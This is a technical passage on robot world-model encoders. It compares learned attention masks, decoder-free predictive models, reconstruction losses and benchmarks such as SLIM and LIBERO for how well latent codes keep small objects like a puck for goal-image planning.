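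The right mask depends on what the model is for. *EmbodiedVAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate videos in which a robot arm follows given commands, and it describes the arm as a small but crucial part of the picture. It uses masks of the arm to train an encoder for the arm alone and puts everything else into a second code. The object that the robot handles shares this second code with the background, so a puck would compete with the rest of the scene.

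### Learned attention

Two methods from 2026 replace the person's mask with one that the model learns. Both build on DreamerV3 and divide the image into a grid of 8 by 8 cells. Both train mainly on inverse dynamics, which means predicting the robot's action from two consecutive frames. This requires the model to use information about whatever the action changed.

In *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026), a small network predicts from the previous latent state how strongly to attend to each cell. Multiplying the image by the resulting mask dims the other cells before the image reaches the encoder. The decoder reconstructs only this filtered image and receives the mask as an extra input. The loss adds two terms to Dreamer's own:

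$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ contains Dreamer's usual losses for the latent dynamics, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss on the filtered image, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is the average attention over the grid, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ is the squared error of the predicted action. If a cell's mask value is $m$, its pixel differences are multiplied by $m$, so its squared error is weighted by $m^2$. The weights can't exceed 1, so the method can help a small object only by reducing the weights of other cells.

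On Cheetah Run, the attention focused on the legs and suppressed the larger torso, so the mask did not simply follow pixel area. When Islam and Huber removed the inverse-dynamics loss, the attention became diffuse. However, their six tasks involve running, hopping, walking, standing and balancing a pole, with no objects to move. On the versions without background videos, the average return was 708, compared with 777 for DreamerV3, and the return on Walker Run was 474, compared with 724. The filter may therefore have removed something useful.

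For a robot arm, inverse dynamics may favour the arm over the puck. The arm's own movement already reveals the action, so seeing the puck as well hardly improves the prediction. Nothing in the loss then requires the mask to include the puck, and the sparsity term slightly rewards leaving it out.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, trained attention with inverse dynamics and a contrastive loss, which makes the attended features of consecutive frames more alike than those of randomly chosen frames. Their model, StarWM, reconstructs the whole image but divides the work between two streams. Features from the attended cells enter the world model's latent state, while a separate VAE encodes the whole scene to fill in the rest and plays no part when the agent plans or imagines. If $M$ is the attention on a cell, limited to 1, the decoder combines the two streams as

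$$\hat{F} = M\,\hat{F}^{\text{fg}} + (1-M)\,\hat{F}^{\text{bg}},$$

where $\hat{F}^{\text{fg}}$ comes from the latent state and $\hat{F}^{\text{bg}}$ from the separate VAE. The pixel loss itself is unweighted, but errors in a cell train the latent state only to the extent that the cell has attention. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}} + \lambda_{\text{inv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \lambda_{\text{ctr}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} + \beta_{\text{bg}}\mathcal{L}^{\text{bg}}_{\text{KL}},$$

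where the first term includes the image loss and the last is the KL term of the separate VAE. The researchers block the gradients of the image loss from reaching the attention parameters, so pixel area can't influence where the model attends through that route.

This design also limits total attention, since each of the four attention maps sums to 1 over the 64 cells, so the values of $M$ sum to at most 4. A small object in a single cell can therefore get full attention, but a large object spread over ten cells can't get it in every cell.

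### Small shapes, moved blocks and untouched blocks

To test how well models represent small objects, Zhang and colleagues placed one large and one small geometric shape in front of constantly changing video frames. The agent's actions changed each shape's form and colour, while both shapes jumped to random positions at every step. The team then trained simple classifiers to read the shapes' properties from the latent state. The classifiers identified the small shape's form only 40% of the time from DreamerV3's state, where guessing would give 25%, and about 99% of the time from StarWM's. With StarWM, accuracy was still 92% after 15 steps of prediction without new images.

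However, in the same experiment, DreamerV3's latent state precisely recorded the positions of both shapes, including the small one. Cong and colleagues' mask encoder likewise captured where an object was but blurred its corners, probably because moving a shape changes more pixels than altering its outline. Position matters more than outline for a goal distance in a pushing task, and DreamerV3's ordinary reconstruction loss preserved it.

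StarWM's state contained almost nothing about the positions. This was intended, because the positions were random and the model could not predict them. When a single shape followed a predictable path, StarWM retained the shape's position through 15 predicted steps.

A puck on a table is a different case, because it stays still until the arm touches it. The most relevant data come from CALVIN, a set of recordings of a simulated robot handling blocks on a table, used with no added video. Attention was measured in 204 frames in which a block was moving. Concentration is the block's share of attention divided by its share of the frame, and the baseline is the same measure with the attention map applied to a different frame.

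| Region | Share of frame | Share of attention | Concentration | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper tip | 1.9% | 16.6% | 8.69 | 2.83 |
| Moving block | 0.7% | 4.2% | 6.09 | 2.56 |
| Other blocks | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.52 | 2.03 |

The moving block received far more attention than its area would predict, though only a quarter as much as the gripper. The untouched blocks received less than the baseline. An encoder that gives a block little attention until the robot moves it is a poor basis for a reward that should lead the robot to that block. These figures describe only attention, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how accurately the latent state recorded the blocks' positions on CALVIN.

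One experiment used a simpler scene with an untouched object that kept its colour and position throughout an episode, whatever the agent did. When the background changed randomly at every step, a linear readout of the latent state explained about 80% of the variance in the object's position, compared with at most 13% when the background was a continuous video. The contrastive loss favours anything that stays similar within an episode and differs between episodes, and a continuous video meets both conditions as well as the object does.

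The same weakness appeared in Reacher. With a continuous video, StarWM had an average return of 391, compared with 881 for DreamerV3, which reconstructs everything. With random frames, StarWM did better, at 690 compared with 450. The stationary target in this task plays the same role as the marker in Ferraro and colleagues' experiment, but here a plain pixel loss preserved it better than learned attention did when the video was continuous. Letting the attention also learn from the task's reward raised StarWM's return with the continuous video to 789. It also raised returns from about 100 to about 300 in Ball-in-cup, where the agent has to catch a ball that it moves only indirectly.

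Zhang and colleagues report that a grid of 8 by 8 cells can be too coarse for tiny objects. In a 64 by 64 image, each cell covers 64 pixels, so the 20-pixel puck fills less than a third of a cell, and part of the arm may occupy the rest. Attending to that cell would then bring both the puck and the arm into the latent state.

To test the limit, the researchers shrank the simulated bodies in Cheetah Run and Walker Walk to a quarter of their usual pixel area. On plain backgrounds, StarWM and DreamerV3 did about as well as before. With random video frames, StarWM's return on Walker Walk fell from about 850 to about 350. DreamerV3 and a method without reconstruction also got worse, so the drop can't be attributed to the grid alone. The results on plain backgrounds show that small size alone need not harm a reconstruction-based model, at least when nothing large competes with the small object.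 The researchers propose a grid of 16 by 16 cells but have not tested it.

### Weights without a task reward

Weights are hard to choose in advance because a goal photograph can concern any object. An encoder whose training masks marked the puck may neglect a cup that the robot has to move to match the next goal photograph. Gradient weights don't require choosing an object, but they rely on whatever matters having strong edges, while inverse dynamics relies on whatever matters changing with the robot's actions. Islam and Huber acknowledge that their method treats the features that predict actions and the features that matter for the task as the same.

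Zhang and colleagues argue that observations alone can't show whether something predictable but uncontrollable is relevant, and that a reward supplies this information. A robot that learns from a goal image usually has no separate reward. Latent distance can't replace it, because a distance computed from a code that omits the puck provides no signal for the attention to include it. The information would have to come from another source, such as a few labelled images.

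Nobody used the codes from PatchVAE, Segmentation Dreamer, StarWM or TaskSense to measure the distance to a goal image. Gupta and colleagues tested PatchVAE on classification, and the other three methods trained policies on rewards from the task itself. A high return on these rewards shows that the code contains the relevant object, but not how much the object would affect a distance between codes. A plot of latent distance against the puck's true distance from its goal, like the ones in ROLL, would show whether a deep encoder trained with a weighted loss has the same ceiling as the linear model.

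## Encoders trained with and without a pixel loss

Masks, difference images and loss weights change what the decoder has to rebuild. A more radical remedy is to train the encoder without a decoder, so that the loss never sums errors over pixels. This removes the advantage that a pixel loss gives large objects, but doesn't guarantee that the code keeps small ones. On a benchmark built around small objects, a decoder-free model lost them completely.

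### Predicting codes instead of pixels

A decoder-free world model learns by predicting its own future codes. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the encoder and predictor of their model, LeWM, together on the loss

$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the code of the image at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $Z$ is a batch of codes. With the first term alone, the encoder could give every image the same code and the prediction would be perfect. SIGReg rules this out by penalising codes whose distribution differs from a standard normal one. Neither term contains a pixel, so an object's area has no built-in weight. What counts is how predictable a feature is. Suppose every latent dimension has a variance of 1. A dimension that follows the position of a line painted on the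 table adds no prediction error, because the line never moves during an episode. One that follows a random flicker of the lamp adds about 1, because the best guess is the average. The encoder can therefore fill its code with features like the line and leave out the puck, either because the puck's movements are hard to predict or because predicting the other features doesn't require it.

Zhang and colleagues, who kept a decoder in StarWM, likewise warn that methods without reconstruction may discard relevant information.

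LeWM plans with the cross-entropy method, choosing actions that minimize the squared latent distance to a goal image. It compresses a 224 by 224 image into a code of 192 numbers. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, Maes and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the block's position from the code, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the true positions. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the same kind of network recovered the position of the arm's hand (correlation 0.998) but hardly its rotation (0.21).

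An encoder trained without a pixel loss can therefore produce a code that captures an object's position accurately. But the T-shaped block is large and moves whenever the disc touches it.

### Small objects on SLIM

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested LeWM on small objects in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*. Their simulated benchmark, SLIM, shows a flat arena from above, with a disc-shaped pusher, up to three small objects and two coloured zones. An object covers about 0.3% of the frame, compared with 0.5% for the puck in the worked example. The pusher only has to reach a zone itself on the easy tier, but has to push a particular object into one on the other three tiers.

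LeWM succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T but in only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM, over three training runs. A scripted controller with access to the true positions solved every trial on the three easier tiers. To find the cause, the researchers trained a network to read positions from LeWM's code. In a frame 512 pixels wide, its error was 168 pixels for the objects and 163 for the pusher, about the same as always guessing the pusher's average position (165).

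LeWM's code omitted both the pusher and the objects, whereas in the failures of Skew-Fit and LEXA the distance depended mostly on the arm and little on the object. The code may have described only things that stay fixed, such as the zones, but the position tests did not cover these.

To test whether size was the problem, Strohm and colleagues changed the simulator and retrained LeWM on each version. They also trained a variant with an inverse-dynamics loss, computed by a small extra network. The "frame changed" column gives the share of pixels that change per step when the pusher moves at random.

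| Version of SLIM | Frame changed | LeWM | LeWM with inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35% | 0.5% | 32.3% |
| Objects twice as wide | 0.36% | 0% | 33.5% |
| Lighter objects, faster pusher twice as wide | 1.10% | 10.0% | 55.8% |
| Lighter objects, faster pusher nearly three times as wide | 1.65% | 53.0% | 59.5% |

Quadrupling the objects' area did not help LeWM. Strohm and colleagues conclude that the share of the frame that responds to actions matters, not the size of the objects. In Push-T, where LeWM works unaided, that share is 0.57%, which is consistent with a threshold above 0.36%.

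The results in the table may have other explanations. The encoder learned from recordings of a scripted policy, not from random actions, and in the standard version at least one object moved in two thirds of the recorded steps. Enlarging the objects may therefore have changed the training images more than one would expect from the 0.36%. The two versions that revived LeWM also enlarged the pusher, to up to eight times its original area, and the researchers do not say which change made the difference. So pixel area may still matter for the part of the scene that the robot controls directly. Each cell comes from a single training run.

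### An inverse-dynamics loss and an added decoder

Adding an inverse dynamics loss recovered much of the lost performance. Averaged over three training runs, the success rate on standard SLIM rose from 0.3% to 34.8%, and the error in reading positions from the code fell to 8.5 pixels for the pusher and 15 for the objects. When the researchers shuffled the actions so that the network had to predict the wrong ones, success dropped to 0.2%. The gain therefore came from information about the actions, not from the larger network.

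The recovery of the objects is surprising, because the pusher's movement alone reveals the action. Strohm and colleagues do not derive this result and call it an empirical finding. Results at different loss weights suggest that objects are harder to recover than the pusher. At a weight of 0.3, the pusher reached its zone every time on the easy tier, but success on the hard tier was only 7%, compared with 17% at a weight of 1. A larger encoder trained for the same number of epochs lost much of the benefit. Its position error for the objects was 72 pixels, and success fell to 3.3%.

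Even the repaired model pushes poorly. Over three training runs, it succeeded on 99% of easy trials, 24% of medium ones, 16% of hard ones and none of the very hard ones. Its success on medium trials is weak evidence that the distance tracks the object. In these trials, the pusher, object and zone start on one line and the goal image shows the pusher directly behind the object, so a planner that only matched the pusher's position could push the object into place by accident. A policy that ignored the goal and always moved in one well-chosen direction solved 20% of the medium trials and none of the hard ones, where the push has to change direction.

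Strohm and colleagues also tested an added patch decoder, which they describe only briefly. Without inverse dynamics, the decoder did not fix the neglect of the pusher, and the error for its position stayed at 166 pixels. With inverse dynamics, the decoder reduced the error slightly, from 8.5 to 7.4 pixels. In this scene, whether the code contained the pusher depended on the action signal, and reconstruction added little.

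Some of the remaining failures have little to do with the encoder. When the researchers kept the same code and distance but replaced the single goal image with three successive ones (the pusher behind the object, the object halfway, the object in the zone), success rose from 27% to 62% on the medium tier and from 16% to 55% on the hard tier. A nearer goal is easier to plan for, partly because the model's prediction errors accumulate over fewer steps.

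### What reconstruction costs in ALPS

SLIM adds a decoder to a model that had none, whereas the ablation in *ALPS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the pixel objective from a model that normally has one. ALPS is an image encoder that learns from still pictures and captions. World models and robot policies then use its frozen codes. Its first training stage combines four objectives: matching images with captions, writing captions, rebuilding the pixels, and matching patches between two crops of the same picture. For the ablation, the researchers trained each variant from scratch on a tenth of the usual schedule, leaving out one or more objectives.

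They then tested the frozen codes in two ways. The first test uses a state probe, a small network that takes the codes of the last 16 frames from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The probe estimates where the movable objects are now, or where they will be one or three seconds later given the robot's actions. They report its error relative to that of the variant with all four objectives. The second test trains a new decoder on the frozen codes and measures its average absolute pixel error.

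| Training objectives | State-probe error | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| No reconstruction | 0.915 | 0.194 |
| No captioning | 0.957 | 0.112 |
| No patch matching | 1.008 | 0.113 |
| Caption matching only | 1.033 | 0.200 |

The encoder trained without reconstruction had an 8.5% lower state-probe error, although its pixel error was 72% higher. Its advantage on the state probe grew from 4% for current positions to 13% for positions three seconds ahead. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the objectives competing for the encoder's capacity. Removing captioning, an objective unrelated to pixels, also helped, by 4.3%, which supports this interpretation.

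Removing reconstruction helped only when the other objectives still trained the encoder to represent the scene well. The encoder in the last row, which learned only from caption matching, also had no pixel loss, but its object positions were less accurate than those of the encoder with all four objectives. Results for public encoders were also mixed. On the same probe, at the full training schedule, DINOv3, which learns without rebuilding pixels, had an error of 0.870, and MAE, which learns by rebuilding hidden parts of images, had 0.990. But CLIP, which learns only from captions, had 1.194.

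The probe's errors are averages over objects, so they don't show whether small objects gained more than large ones. The probe also learns to find object positions in the codes and can amplify a faint signal, which a plain distance can't do. ALPS encodes an image as 196 patch codes of 768 numbers each, as many numbers as the image has colour values. Unlike a VAE, it doesn't have to compress the scene into a few dozen dimensions, so the neglect derived for VAEs would be weaker in ALPS.

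### Decoding from a frozen encoder

Evidence in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. Their world model, NFWM, uses a normalizing flow, a network that can run in reverse, so the code determines the image exactly. Training maximises the probability of the next image, so every pixel affects the loss. They compared NFWM with LeWM and with SMWM, a decoder-free model that uses inverse dynamics instead of SIGReg to keep its codes from becoming identical.

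Li and colleagues froze the encoders of LeWM and SMWM and trained decoders on LIBERO images with a squared pixel error. Decoders with 12 layers gave poor results, and those with 24 layers reproduced the general layout but still distorted or blurred parts of the robot and the objects. NFWM's reconstructions preserved the gripper, mug and plate more closely. The researchers conclude that fine details are less accessible in the codes of the models trained without a decoder.

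The loss of detail could also come from the size of the code, not just the absence of a pixel loss. LeWM and SMWM encode each image as one short vector, while the flow's code has as many numbers as the image. A VAE with a code as short as theirs would also lose detail, despite its pixel loss.

In general, a sharp reconstruction is good evidence that the code contains a detail, provided the detail varies between test images. A decoder can learn to draw an unchanging table without information from the code, but it can't reliably place the mug unless the code contains the mug's position. A blurred reconstruction is much weaker evidence that a detail is missing, because the new decoder is trained with a pixel loss, which small objects barely affect. In the arm-and-puck example, a decoder that gets the arm right and omits the puck has already removed 97% of the error. The code might still contain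 the puck's position in a form that the decoder has not learned to use. Doubling the number of decoder layers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Probes for position avoid this problem because their loss concerns only the object. The two tests gave opposite results in the ALPS ablation, where removing reconstruction made the decoded images much worse but the object positions easier to read. The result from Li and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since one result concerns the appearance of the scene and the other concerns where things are, which matters more for a pushing task. For grasping, the exact angle of the gripper matters too, and LeWM's code was poor at rotation in both kinds of test.

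Li and colleagues also tested how well each model's latent distance works for choosing actions. In each of 50 LIBERO scenes, a robot had to put a mug on a plate. For each model, they chose the one of 50 candidate action sequences with the smallest predicted distance to the goal image. The chosen sequence succeeded in 46.0% of scenes with NFWM, 32.7% with SMWM and 23.3% with LeWM. A random choice would have succeeded in 26.0%.

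The researchers then replaced the predicted outcomes with encoded images of the actual outcomes in the simulator. NFWM rose to 54.0%, SMWM to 50.0% and LeWM to 44.7%. Most of LeWM's deficit therefore came from its predictions, and its blurry code still supported a distance far better than chance. Detail isn't enough either, since NFWM reached only 54%. A sequence can succeed and still end with a scene that looks unlike the goal image, and the distance then ranks it too low.

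### Complete codes and patch distances

A code can preserve everything in an image and still give a poor goal distance. NFWM's encoder is invertible, so it can't lose the object, but NFWM succeeded on only 34% of Push-T trials without an added inverse-dynamics loss, compared with 86% when the loss was included. Each figure comes from one training run. Li and colleagues point out that stretching one axis of the code leaves reconstruction perfect but can change which plan is closest to the goal.

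Summing over patch codes can bring back the influence of pixel area, even if the encoder was trained without a pixel loss. NFWM adds up squared differences over all its patches. If the puck fits inside one patch, the arm covers 30, and each patch's code changes by a similar amount when its contents move, the arm contributes 30 times as much to the distance as the puck. This is an estimate of the risk, because Li and colleagues did not measure how much each object contributes.

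The choice of goal image can reduce the neglect of small objects. In the real-robot tests of *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of latent world models of different sizes, the robot has the same pose in the goal image as at the start, so the visible difference is the object's position. The planner can't reduce the distance by copying the arm's pose, because the arm already matches. But reaching for the object moves the arm away from its pose in the goal image, so a distance that includes the arm increases before the object moves.
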